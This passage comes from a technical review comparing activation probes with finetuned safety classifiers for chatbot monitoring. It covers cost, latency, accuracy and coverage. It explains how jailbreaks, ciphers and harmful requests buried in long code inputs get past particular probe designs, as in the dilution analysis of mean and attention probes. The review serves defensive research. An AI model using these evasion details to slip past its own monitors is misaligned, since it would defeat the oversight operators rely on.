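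Caching matters even more when a detector checks a reply while the chatbot is writing it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe an Anthropic detector that reads the user's message and then evaluates the reply in batches of tokens, in the context of the whole exchange. They say that prompt caching makes this possible without much extra computation. If the message and the reply have 1,000 tokens each and the detector checks the reply every 100 tokens, it would process 15,500 tokens by starting from the beginning at each check, but only 2,000 with caching. Their probe needs to keep only a running average of its scores from one token to the next, which is a single number.

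### Larger probes

A probe can also use activations from more than one layer. Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations from all layers into one list and gave each number its own weight. With *L* layers of width *d*, this takes 2*Ld* FLOPs per token. They estimate about 377,000 FLOPs per token for Gemma 3 27B, while using Gemma 3 4B as a separate detector takes 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

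Their estimate assumes 46 layers of width 4,096. McKenzie and colleagues list 62 layers of width 5,376 for the same model, which gives about 667,000 FLOPs and a ratio of 12,000. Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the probe adds practically no computation holds with either set of figures, because even the higher FLOP count is about 0.001% of what Gemma 3 27B does anyway.

Meyoyan and Del Corro built a more complex probe with 35 million parameters. It runs a small attention network on every layer of Llama 3.2 3B to summarise the tokens, and another to combine the summaries. By the 2*N* rule, it needs about 70 million FLOPs per token. That is over 4,000 times as many as the attention probe of McKenzie and colleagues, but about 1% of what Llama 3.2 3B uses and less than 0.5% of what an 8B detector uses.

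### Measured delays

Meyoyan and Del Corro also timed their probes and three separate detectors. They ran 2,000 ToxicChat prompts one at a time, with Llama 3.2 3B as the monitored model. Each separate detector processed the prompt before the monitored model did. Their paper mentions an RTX 3090 graphics card for training the probes but does not name the hardware used for these timings.

| Set-up | Time per prompt | Peak GPU memory |
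|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B alone | 26.4 ms | 6.5 GB |
| with a probe that pools activations | 29.7 ms | 6.5 GB |
| with a probe that weights tokens and layers | 30.9 ms | 6.7 GB |
| with the 35-million-parameter probe | 40.3 ms | 7.0 GB |
| with ToxicChat-T5 (0.78B) | 88.3 ms | 8.0 GB |
| with WildGuard (7B) | 100.3 ms | 21.1 GB |
| with Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 123.2 ms | 22.8 GB |

The probes added 3 to 14 ms and the separate detectors added 62 to 97 ms. The monitored model produced only one token in this test. A real reply has hundreds of tokens and takes much longer, so the detectors would account for a smaller share of the total wait than in the table. The user would still notice the full delay before the first word, unless the operator ran the detector and the monitored model at the same time.

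These times are not proportional to the FLOP counts. The largest probe adds about 1% to the arithmetic but 52% to the time. ToxicChat-T5 has a ninth of WildGuard's parameters but added 62 ms, compared with WildGuard's 74 ms. When a GPU handles one short prompt at a time, fixed delays, such as starting each operation and fetching parameters from memory, can take longer than the arithmetic. FLOPs are therefore a better guide to the computing bill of a busy service than to the delay for one user.

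Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found a similar gap. On an RTX 3090, WildGuard took 50 ms, Llama Guard 3 took 74 ms and the 9B version of ShieldGemma took 90 ms. A probe took 4 ms when it shared the monitored model's pass through the text, and 26 ms when the model had to run just for the probe. The probe ran on an RTX 3070 Mobile, a slower laptop chip, which probably put it at a disadvantage. But the models in the main experiments had only 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, so the 26 ms would rise with a larger model.

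### Writing takes longer than reading

Detectors that write out their reasoning are much slower than expected from their FLOP counts. Liu and colleagues timed RealGuard and its competitors in batches of eight inputs on unspecified GPUs.

| Detector | Time per input | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 29 ms | 3 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 62 ms | 3 |
| WildGuard 7B | 74 ms | 21 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 33 ms | 12 |
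| Qwen3Guard 8B | 64 ms | 12 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 425 ms | 279 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 792 ms | 285 |
| CoLaGuard 8B | 59 ms | 13 |
| RealGuard 1B | 27 ms | 15 |
| RealGuard 8B | 57 ms | 15 |

Llama Guard 3 and GuardReasoner 8B both derive from Llama 3.1 8B. For a 500-token input, Llama Guard 3 processes about 503 tokens and GuardReasoner about 785. GuardReasoner therefore does 56% more arithmetic, but it took 27 times as long. A GPU can process all the input tokens together, but it has to generate new tokens one at a time, fetching the model's parameters from memory for each. The difference in time between the two detectors is about 2.7 ms per generated token. At that rate, WildGuard would take 77 ms, close to the measured 74 ms.

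Generating less text saves more time than using a smaller model. RealGuard 8B, which reasons in internal steps, gave its verdicts more than seven times as fast as GuardReasoner 1B. Explanations add time only when someone asks for them. RealGuard's separate explanation model takes 218 to 245 ms, and ThinkGuard, a detector that gives its verdict first, takes 1,453 ms. If an operator wanted explanations for 1% of conversations, RealGuard's would add about 2.5 ms to the average.

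Small differences in the table are weak evidence that one detector's design is faster than another's. Liu and colleagues also timed their 8B control model, which they had trained on labels alone. It took 68 ms, compared with 57 ms for RealGuard, even though it generated the same number of tokens and skipped the internal steps. Something other than the detectors' design must therefore account for the 11 ms difference.

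Differences between studies are larger. Llama Guard 3 took 29 ms in the RealGuard tests and 74 ms in Llorente-Saguer's, and it added 97 ms in Meyoyan and Del Corro's. WildGuard was faster than Llama Guard 3 in two of these studies but two and a half times slower in the third. This may be because the studies let WildGuard write different numbers of tokens, since a researcher who needs only a score can stop after the first relevant token. An operator who has to meet a limit on delays should time the candidate models on the actual hardware, with messages of typical length.

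### Memory

A separate detector occupies GPU memory even when it has nothing to check. Meyoyan and Del Corro measured an added 16.3 GB for Llama Guard 3, 14.6 GB for WildGuard and 1.5 GB for ToxicChat-T5. These figures are close to two bytes per parameter, the usual storage size. The probes added at most 0.5 GB.

An 8B detector adds 11% to both the memory and the computation needed for a 70B model, which takes up about 140 GB at two bytes per parameter. The two percentages differ for a mixture of experts, because all its parameters have to be in memory even though each token uses only a few. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, which takes up about 60 GB, an 8B detector adds 27% to the memory and 267% to the computation.

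Memory may be the deciding factor on small machines. Llama 3.2 3B and Llama Guard 3 together used 22.8 GB when processing one short prompt at a time. A 24 GB card such as the RTX 3090 can hold both, but has little memory left for long conversations or several users at once.

### Labels

Probes and finetuned detectors both need labelled examples, and the time people spend labelling can make these the most expensive part of development. For ShieldGemma, three raters judged each of 15,000 examples, a total of 45,000 judgements. A probe can be trained on far fewer examples. Llorente-Saguer used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts for each model. The simplest probe, the difference between the two groups' average activations, takes less than a millisecond to compute and stopped improving at 50 prompts of each kind.

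These savings may not extend to larger probes or to less clear-cut harms. The prompts in Llorente-Saguer's study were short, direct requests in English. Meyoyan and Del Corro's smallest dataset has 7,000 examples, and they say it is unclear how few examples would be enough, especially for their 35-million-parameter probe. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on about a quarter of the available conversations and found that using more did not help.

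A language model can also reduce the cost of labels for both probes and finetuned detectors. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write and label their training examples in about three hours, and used the same set for both. Cunningham and colleagues took their probe's labels from a finetuned Claude Sonnet 4, a much more expensive detector than the probe. They found that labels from their ordinary synthetic data worked about as well, so a developer can train a probe without first finetuning a large detector.

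### Training and stored activations

The advantage of a million to one disappears in training. McKenzie and colleagues report these times:

| Trained detector | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, from stored activations | up to 2 hours | one A100 (40 GB) |
| Finetuned Llama 3.1 8B | about 2 hours | one H100 |
| Finetuned Gemma 3 12B | about 3 hours | one H100 NVL |

The probe was still cheaper to train, but only slightly, because the H100 is faster and more expensive than the A100. Computing the activations beforehand also required two H100s and about 400 GB of RAM. Computing for the whole project cost about $7,000, including failed attempts. Debugging was most expensive for the finetuned detectors.

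The probe's advantage grows when a developer wants to try many versions, because the large model doesn't have to run again once its activations are stored. Meyoyan and Del Corro tested about 100 configurations for each dataset. Finetuning an 8B model 100 times, at two GPU-hours per run, would take 200 GPU-hours.

Detectors that learn to reason need more training. RealGuard 8B took 120 GPU-hours and the 1B version took 24, not counting the search for good settings or the training of the GuardReasoner models that Liu and colleagues started from. Even so, running the detector on a busy service would soon take more GPU time than this training. At 57 ms per input, and assuming similar GPUs, the detector would use another 120 GPU-hours after about 7.6 million inputs. A service with a million conversations a day would reach that number in eight days.

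Stored activations take up far more space than text. One layer of Llama 3.3 70B produces 8,192 numbers per token, or about 16 kilobytes at two bytes each. A million tokens take up roughly 4 megabytes as text, but their activations take up 16 gigabytes for one layer and 1.3 terabytes for all 80. McKenzie and colleagues stored 414 gigabytes of datasets and activations for less than $10 a month, so price is no obstacle at this scale. Privacy may be a bigger problem, since Meyoyan and Del Corro warn that activations can contain sensitive information from the prompts. They recommend restricting access to activations and not keeping them long.

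### Changing the monitored model or the policy

A finetuned detector reads text, so the operator can keep it when the monitored model changes. A probe is specific to one model because it reads that model's activations. It can't run on a new model whose layers have a different width, because its list of weights has the wrong length. If the width is the same, the probe will run, but the activations may no longer mean what they did.

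Llorente-Saguer tested this by training probes on four small models before instruction training, then applying them to the instruction-trained versions. At a false positive rate of 1%, three of the transferred probes had recall 1 to 7 points lower than probes trained directly on the instruction-trained versions. For Gemma 3, recall fell from 75% to 18%, but AUROC fell only from 0.98 to 0.92, so an operator who checked only AUROC could have missed most of the loss in recall. Training a new probe on the instruction-trained version restored performance, which shows that the information was still in the activations but in a different place.

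Retraining a probe for a new model takes little compute if the developer has kept the labelled examples. The developer runs the new model on them once and trains a probe on the resulting activations, but also has to choose a layer and a threshold again and repeat the tests. A company that updates its model every few weeks has to do this work for each release, and one that offers ten models needs ten probes.

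A text detector is also easier to adapt to a change of policy, at least in principle, because the operator can edit the written rules in its input. However, the rules have little effect on some detectors, such as Llama Guard 3 in the test with regulatory rules. A probe has no input for rules. Meyoyan and Del Corro note that probes cannot adapt to a new kind of harm without retraining, so each change requires new labels.

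### Who can use a probe

McKenzie and colleagues call text detectors black-box methods and probes white-box methods, because probes depend on the monitored model's internal activations. A company that runs its own model can use either kind. Anyone who runs an open model on their own machines can too, if their software gives access to the activations during a conversation.

A business that uses a chatbot through another company's online service normally receives only the text. It can run a finetuned detector on that text or rely on whatever checks the provider offers. It could also feed the text to a small open model and train a probe on that model's activations, as in Llorente-Saguer's 26 ms measurement, but running a second model on every conversation would use up most of the computation that a probe normally saves.

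## Experiments that compare finetuned detectors with probes

A probe needs roughly a millionth of the computation of a detector with 8 billion parameters, as long as the operator runs the monitored model. An operator might accept some loss of accuracy for this saving, but published estimates of the loss vary. For example, a simple probe scored ten points higher than Llama Guard 3 in one study and eight points lower in another. Much of the variation comes from which examples the researchers trained each detector on and how they measured success.

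### How a probe scores a whole text

A probe has to turn the activations of many tokens into one score. Most probes first multiply each token's activations by a list of learned weights and add up the products, which gives the token's score *s*. These probes differ mainly in how they combine the token scores.

Suppose a message has six tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the two high scores belong to the words "launder money".

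| Probe | Score for the whole text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | average of all *s* | 0.35 |
| Last token | *s* of the last token | 0.10 |
| Maximum | highest *s* | 0.90 |
| Attention | sum of *w* × *s*, where *w* = e^*q* / (sum of e^*q* over all tokens) | 0.69 |
| Moving average | highest *m*, where *m* = 0.5 × *s* + 0.5 × (*m* of the previous token), starting from 0 | 0.64 |

In the attention probe, each token's *q* comes from a second list of weights. The example assumes a *q* of 2 for "launder" and "money" and 0 for the rest, so each of the two words gets 39% of the weight and each other token about 5%. If the last two tokens had the high *q* instead, the score would drop to 0.18. McKenzie and colleagues show a real case in which "jammer" had a high token score, but the probe gave most weight to "research" and "purposes" and rated the message low-stakes. They also tested a softmax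 probe, which has no second list and calculates the weights from the token scores.

The moving average, which Cunningham and colleagues used, is less affected by a single odd token than the maximum is. If only the third token had scored high, the maximum would still be 0.90, but the moving average would peak at 0.49. The moving average is also less affected by long inputs than the mean is. With another 594 harmless tokens in the message, the mean would fall to 0.10 and the moving average would barely change.

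### Detecting high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes and finetuned language models on the same examples to detect high-stakes conversations, in which the model's words or actions could have substantial real-world consequences. Such conversations don't necessarily break a safety policy. For example, a patient who asks for medical advice has done nothing wrong. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma detect policy violations, so the researchers finetuned their own detectors.

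GPT-4o wrote the training data. It began with pairs of situations on the same subject, such as a school class that discovers a chemical plant dumping waste into the sea and another class that is losing interest in its compost bin. It then wrote a message for each situation, varying the tone, length, style and language, and rated the stakes of every message from 1 to 10. The researchers dropped messages rated 4 to 7, which left about 8,000. Some words were strong clues to the stakes, since a classifier that only counted words reached 88.9% accuracy on this data.

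The test data came from six external datasets with 6,461 cases in total. Five cover attempts to get harmful answers from a chatbot, AI systems using software tools, medical reports, conversations between doctors and patients, and social media posts about mental health. The sixth, Aya Redteaming, contains short prompts meant to provoke harmful behaviour, and many of these prompts depend on knowledge of a particular culture. GPT-4o labelled the test cases too, and the researchers again removed the ambiguous ones.

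The researchers made detectors from Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models with 1, 8 and 12 billion parameters. They replaced each model's output layer with one that gives a single score, then finetuned the whole model. They also used the same models, along with Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, as prompted classifiers.

The attention probe on Llama 3.3 70B had an average AUROC of 0.916 over the six test sets, compared with more than 0.99 on new synthetic messages. It did better than the finetuned 1B models and the finetuned Gemma 3 12B, and slightly worse than the finetuned Llama 3.1 8B. The softmax and mean probes did almost as well as the attention probe, while the last-token probe consistently did poorly. The researchers suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it, so a probe has to take every token into account.

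Probes on smaller monitored models worked almost as well, with AUROCs of 0.913 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.887 for Llama 3.1 8B. It is less clear whether a probe beats prompting the same model. For the prompted Llama 3.1 8B, the paper reports an AUROC of 0.877 in one passage, just below the probe's, but 0.916 in a table. For the prompted Llama 3.3 70B, the two figures are 0.929 and 0.970, both above the probe's.

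### Recall at a low false positive rate

Probes look weaker at a false positive rate of 1%, where the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. The prompted Llama 3.1 8B also caught more than the probes at this rate, although its AUROC was lower. The 12-point gap may be weak evidence about the effect of finetuning, because prompted classifiers did well here. On the examples of people seeking harmful answers, the finetuned detectors missed about as much as the probes at low false positive rates, and a prompted classifier did clearly better than both.

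The finetuned detectors may also have performed below their potential. For Gemma 3 12B, the number of small batches combined before each parameter update made a large difference. On the conversations with software tools, AUROC was around 0.9 with one value of this training setting and below 0.7 with another. A single setting could therefore matter more than the choice between a probe and a detector. A poor value would also explain why the 12B detector did worse than the 8B one, which is hard to attribute to size.

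### Two test sets with opposite results

The researchers had no development data for Aya Redteaming or the mental health posts, so these two datasets are the best tests of how the methods handle unfamiliar text. On Aya, the probe's AUROC was about 0.90, higher than that of every language model except the prompted Llama 3.3 70B. On the mental health posts, almost every language model, including most of the 1B models, beat the probes.

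The result on Aya may have more to do with Llama 3.3 70B than with probes. The stakes of Aya's prompts are hard to judge. Two people who each sorted a sample into high and low stakes agreed on only 58% of the prompts. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that language models also disagree about the stakes, and the two best methods both relied on Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers don't know why the probes did badly on the mental health posts. Ambiguity is an unlikely explanation, because people agreed with each other on 85% of the sampled posts and with GPT-4o on 92%, though the samples contained only about 20 posts. Some of the false alarms were very short posts without context, such as "What's the schedule?" Others were long posts in which a person described depression but also mentioned ways of coping.

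In hand-written tests, a single word could change the probe's rating. The probe rated a question about carrying a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted "emergency". It also failed on prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering".

### Adding examples from the place of use

An operator can collect examples from its own service and continue training the probe on them. McKenzie and colleagues simulated this on the four test sets that had development data. As few as 32 labelled examples, half of them high-stakes, improved the probe noticeably. With more examples, the probe's average AUROC rose above that of the prompted Llama 3.3 70B, the strongest of the untrained classifiers. The synthetic messages remained useful even when the researchers added 256 real examples.

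The researchers acknowledge that they didn't give the finetuned detectors these examples, so nobody knows whether the detectors would have improved more or less than the probes. The detectors would probably have improved somewhat, since Llama Guard adapted well to ToxicChat with about 1,000 labelled messages. The experiment shows that an operator can adapt a probe with very little labelling, but not that an adapted probe beats an adapted detector.

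### Detecting requests for help with bioweapons

Cunningham and colleagues chose a narrower target, requests for information about building biological weapons, which people actively try to hide. They trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were such requests. Claude models wrote the prompts, and the researchers disguised many of them with ciphers, other languages and jailbreak templates.

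The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 disguised questions, some disguised in ways that were absent from the training data. Another 2,500 came from people who had tried to get past other classifiers and had obtained harmful answers. Many of the harmless test prompts sounded dangerous, so false positive rates were probably higher than on ordinary traffic.

The monitored model was the largest in a family of Claude 3 Sonnet models. The researchers finetuned four smaller models from the family, which need about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much computation as the largest, and compared them with each method that needs less computation. They measured performance by log-space AUROC, which averages recall over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%.

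| Method | Added computation | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | below the 0.6% detector |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | between the 2% and 9% detectors |
| Suffix probe | 3% | between the 2% and 9% detectors |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | about level with the 25% detector |

The computation figures for the probes and the retrained layer are partly illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the design of its models confidential. The suffix probe requires more computation than the other probes because the monitored model has to process an extra question at the end of the prompt, about whether the text contains information that enables biological harm. The probe reads the activations of the question's last token.

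The moving-average probe is trained in the same way as the mean probe, on average activations. They differ only in testing, when the moving-average probe scores each token separately and tracks the moving average of the scores. This change raised the probe's performance from below that of the smallest detector to above that of a detector using more than three times as much computation. Because the change requires no retraining, an operator disappointed by a probe should try other ways of combining the token scores before moving to a larger detector.

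For a monitored model with 70 billion parameters, 2% and 9% would correspond to detectors with 1.4 and 6.3 billion parameters. This is less favourable to probes than the result for high-stakes conversations, where a probe on a 70B model performed about as well as detectors with 8 and 12 billion parameters. The researchers trained each small Claude detector on an amount of text proportional to its size, and they note that longer training, or training to imitate a larger model, could shift the comparison in favour of small detectors.

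### Why retraining one layer works so well

Cunningham and colleagues built their smallest partially retrained detector by training only a copy of the last layer to finish the added question about biological harm with "harmful" or "not". It performed about as well as, or slightly better than, a separate detector that adds 25% to the computation.

Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement. All these versions performed slightly worse than a fully finetuned copy of the largest model, and they differed from each other no more than repeated training runs did.

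The error on training data may help explain why retraining a single layer is enough. On prompts like those in training, the partially retrained detectors made much larger errors than fully finetuned detectors with the same test results, and their errors resembled those of much smaller detectors. They matched the fully finetuned detectors only on unfamiliar prompts, which the researchers attribute to the larger model they were built on.

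A plausible explanation is that the large model already has to decode a prompt written in a cipher or a rare language in order to answer it, and its later layers can use the result. The retrained layer then only has to recognise that the decoded request is dangerous. A small separate detector has to decode the prompt itself, and what it learns from the disguises in its training data may not help with new ones. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment did not test it directly.

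A developer who compares detector designs only on held-out training data would probably reject the single retrained layer, even though it does better on new attacks than its score on that data suggests.

The shared design can also delay the reply slightly when it is used to check a user's message, because the monitored model must process the added question. A small separate detector can run at the same time as the model. For checking replies, the shared design would probably add less delay than a separate detector, because a probe or retrained layer can score tokens as the model writes them, but the researchers tested their methods only on prompts.

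### Probes with adjustable computation

A simple probe adds up the contributions of individual activations, so it cannot represent a pattern in which two activations indicate harm only when they occur together. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extended the probe to cover such combinations. Their version first averages the activations over all tokens into one list *z* and then computes:

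score = *b* + *w*·*z* + Σ *λ*(*u*·*z*)^2 + Σ *λ*(*u*·*z*)^3 + Σ *λ*(*u*·*z*)^4 + Σ *λ*(*u*·*z*)^5

A dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the products. Each sum covers 64 learned lists *u*, each with its own weight *λ*. The first two terms, *b* + *w*·*z*, are an ordinary linear probe. With only two activations, the square works out as:

(*u*₁*z*₁ + *u*₂*z*₂)^2 = *u*₁²*z*₁² + 2*u*₁*u*₂*z*₁*z*₂ + *u*₂²*z*₂²

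The middle part contributes only if both activations differ from zero. The higher powers cover combinations of three, four and five activations.

Oldfield and colleagues trained the linear probe first, froze it, and then added higher powers one at a time, so the operator can stop after any term and still have a working probe. The stopping point can also depend on how difficult each text is. With a limit of 0.2, the calculation stops once the estimated probability of harm is below 0.2 or above 0.8, and only unclear cases use the remaining terms.

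For Gemma 3 27B, the full calculation takes about 1.4 million multiplications per text, compared with 5,376 for the linear part. Gemma itself needs about 27 billion for every token, so stopping early saves less than a ten-thousandth of the work for a single token, and an operator could just as well evaluate every term. The improvement in detection from the extra terms is a more useful result than the reduction in computation.

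On harmful prompts from WildGuardMix, the dataset behind the WildGuard detector, the full version raised F1 over a linear probe by only 0.0 to 1.4 points on the four monitored models. The gains were larger for a few kinds of harm. On Gemma, accuracy rose by almost 10 points for requests involving private information about individuals and for stereotypes and discrimination.

### When only the probe has practised for the test

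Oldfield and colleagues also compared their Gemma probes with other classifiers on WildGuardMix.

| Classifier | Trained on WildGuardMix | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full polynomial probe | yes | 0.885 |
| Linear probe | yes | 0.869 |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | no | 0.866 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, prompted | no | 0.832 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | no | 0.769 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | no | 0.699 |

The linear probe has only 5,377 parameters and leads Llama Guard 3 by 10 points. However, the researchers point out that only the probes were trained on this collection and its criteria for harmfulness. The table omits WildGuard, which would be the most informative comparison because its developers finetuned it on the same training collection.

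Two other public test sets allow a rough comparison between WildGuard and the probes. The WildGuard figures come from its developers' own tests, and the probes again use activations from Gemma 3 27B.

| F1 | ToxicChat | OpenAI's set |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.463 | 0.663 |
| Full polynomial probe | 0.577 | 0.690 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.708 | 0.721 |

On ToxicChat, the polynomial probe found 82% of the toxic messages, but only 44% of the messages it flagged were toxic. Oldfield and colleagues attribute the false alarms mainly to differences in how the datasets define harm. For example, the probe flagged "Show me some bikini wallpapers", which ToxicChat labels as harmless. WildGuard was trained on labels from the same collection as the probe and still did much better. This suggests that finetuning a whole model can help a detector generalise to new data, although WildGuard was also trained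 on replies and started from a different model. A higher threshold for the probe might also have narrowed the gap.

In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a probe with 12.6 million parameters on Llama 3.1 8B. Its F1 on the Aegis 2.0 collection was 0.835, against 0.773 for Llama Guard 3. However, the probe had the advantage of training on other examples from Aegis 2.0, and the researchers copied the detectors' scores from earlier papers. The probe had the same advantage on BeaverTails, but its F1 of 0.827 was lower than WildGuard's 0.844 and the 0.899 of BeaverDam, a 7B detector. The probe reached an F1 of 0.991 on WildJailbreak, but only after the researchers had left out the jailbreaks.

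### Can a probe beat the model's own refusals?

A chatbot's refusals already serve as a detector of harmful requests, so a probe that flags only the requests the chatbot would refuse anyway adds no protection. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tests whether probes on 15 open models also flag harmful requests that the models would not refuse.

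They used 2,248 existing prompts with misleading wording. Some harmful requests contained slang or spelling mistakes, others came with a persuasive justification, and others used jailbreak techniques. The harmless prompts either used similar jailbreak techniques or contained a few violent-sounding words. The researchers compared each detector with refusals in three steps:

1. They counted how many harmless prompts the chatbot refused. The median was 4.5%, or about 24 of the 536 harmless prompts.
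2. They set the detector's threshold so that it flagged the same number of harmless prompts.
3. They compared the shares of harmful prompts that the chatbot refused and the detector flagged.

The table gives medians over the 15 models. The probes read the activations at the end of the user's message. The probes and the two text classifiers share a training set of 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts. One text classifier uses word counts, and the other uses a small language model that turns each text into a list of numbers.

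| Method | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's own refusals | – | 32.1% |
| Classifier using word counts | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Linear probe | 0.809 | 31.5% |
| Classifier using a small language model | 0.811 | 34.9% |
| Larger probe with a hidden layer | 0.809 | 36.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.811 | 39.5% |

The linear probe caught no more harmful requests than the chatbot itself refused. Neither probe clearly outperformed the small language model, so on most of this data the chatbot's activations added little to what a small text classifier could find. The exception was harmful requests with a persuasive justification, where the linear probe's AUROC was 11 points higher than that of a comparable classifier built on the small language model.

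Llama Guard 3 caught the most, although Meta had trained it on different data that included none of these examples. Its 8-point lead over the linear probe therefore does not isolate the effect of finetuning a whole model. All the methods, including the word counts, had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on ordinary test prompts like those in the training data, and the differences appeared only on the reworded prompts.

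### Reading the decision to refuse

Latent Guard, an earlier probe design, beat both the refusals and Llama Guard 3, but only when it read the activations immediately before the first word of the reply. It compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless examples. It caught 44% of harmful prompts at that position and 23% at the end of the user's message, with the same 200 training examples.

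By that point the chatbot has largely settled how it will reply, so the activations may show its decision to refuse more than the harmfulness of the prompt. To tell these apart, Mishra and colleagues looked at prompts that one model, A, refused and another, B, answered, or the reverse. They computed:

Π = *π*_AB + *π*_BA − 1

Here *π*_AB is the AUROC of the probe on A for predicting A's refusals on these prompts, and *π*_BA is the same for B. If both probes' scores depended only on the prompt and were identical, any gain in predicting A's refusals would be an equal loss in predicting B's, and Π would be 0. A positive value means each probe's scores track its own model's decisions.

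For Latent Guard just before the reply, Π was 0.42, close to the 0.49 for the probability that the model would open with a refusal, which measures the decision directly. For all the probes at the end of the user's message, Π was between 0.05 and 0.15.

A probe that depends on the chatbot's decision to answer or refuse is a poor safeguard against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that gets the chatbot to answer also lowers the probe's score. Part of the apparent gain also came from the way the researchers counted refusals. They counted a reply as an answer if it contained no standard refusal phrase. In a check of 135 such replies to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or cleaned-up answers, or refusals that used different wording.

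With 100 training examples of each kind, a linear probe applied just before the reply caught 8 points more than the chatbot's refusals did. With 2,000 of each, the probe followed the chatbot's decision less closely and caught 2.5 points fewer. It had learned from the additional labels to judge harm, which was less useful on this test than predicting a refusal.

### Why the studies disagree

Probes outperform finetuned detectors by the widest margins in comparisons where the two had unequal training. The probes that beat Llama Guard 3 were, unlike Llama Guard 3, trained on data from the same collection as the test. Only McKenzie and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues trained probes and finetuned detectors on the same examples, and in both studies the best probes performed about as well as small to medium-sized finetuned detectors.

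These two studies still differ in the amount of data they used. Finetuning a whole model adjusts billions of parameters and usually needs more examples than training a probe. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes needed fewer examples than their 8B detector. Their 8,000 messages may have favoured the probes, while the 70,000 prompts in the Anthropic study gave the finetuned detectors more to learn from.

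The best probe design depends on what is being detected. A mean probe did nearly as well as the best design on high-stakes conversations, where evidence tends to be spread over the whole text. It was the worst design on bioweapon prompts, where the dangerous part can be short. Testing only a mean probe would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about probes on the two tasks.

The labels can also give trained methods an advantage. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data for high-stakes conversations, so the probes and finetuned detectors could learn how GPT-4o applies the term "high-stakes", while the prompted classifiers could not. People who checked the labels by hand agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time and with each other 78%. The labels are therefore reasonable, but this advantage could explain a trained detector's lead of a few points over a prompted one.

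AUROC makes probes look closer to larger detectors than they are at the thresholds operators use. On the reworded prompts, the linear probe and Llama Guard 3 had nearly the same AUROC (0.809 and 0.811), but the shares of harmful prompts they caught differed by 8 points. On high-stakes conversations, the prompted Llama 3.1 8B likewise trailed the probes on AUROC, but not at a fixed false positive rate of 1%.

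None of these studies compared a probe, a partially retrained detector and a carefully tuned finetuned detector on the same examples from a real service, measuring recall at a false positive rate of 1% or less. An operator with labelled conversations could run this comparison at modest cost, because a probe and an 8B detector each take only a few hours to train.

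## Coverage: new conditions and behaviour the text does not show

Most of the head-to-head experiments used short prompts in English. A deployed detector must also handle whole code repositories, conversations that turn harmful after several messages, harmless questions that contain alarming words, and other languages. Coverage can therefore mean which harms a detector can recognise, under which conditions it still works, or whether the text contains the evidence at all. Martin and Roger's experiments on transfer between harms mainly concern the first. A detector that recognises a harm well can still miss it in a long document. If a lie and an honest answer use the same words, a detector that reads only those words cannot tell them apart.

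### Long inputs

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes monitoring Gemini 2.5 Flash could recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in inputs of up to about a million tokens. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and multi-turn conversations. They set the thresholds on other short prompts, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

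The test on long inputs used short requests surrounded by related public code. The harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long inputs | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
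| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Moving-average probe | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Maximum-per-head probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 3.3% |
| Windowed attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 13.4% | 0.2% | 20.9% | 13.1% |
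| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 55.4% | 0.2% | 27.4% | 14.8% |

The mean probe fails because it averages over every token, so a 50-token harmful request in a 900,000-token input gets less than 0.006% of the weight.

An attention probe can give the harmful words extra weight, but its softmax weights must add up to 1, and every harmless token gets some of that total. In the earlier six-token example, the words "launder money" together got 79% of the weight. Among 900,000 harmless tokens, they would get about 0.002%. Keeping them at 79% would require a *q* of about 14 instead of 2, and training on short prompts does not push a probe toward such extreme values.

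In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the plain attention probe raised no false alarms on long harmless inputs and missed 88% of the attacks. This contradicts their claim that softmax weighting triggers too often on long inputs. It fits better with their point that taking a maximum prevents dilution.

### Taking the maximum

The maximum-per-head probe has several lists of weights, called heads, each of which can learn a different sign of an attack. Every head scores every token and keeps only its highest score *s*, and the probe adds these up:

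score = max(*s*₁) + max(*s*₂) + … + max(*s*_H)

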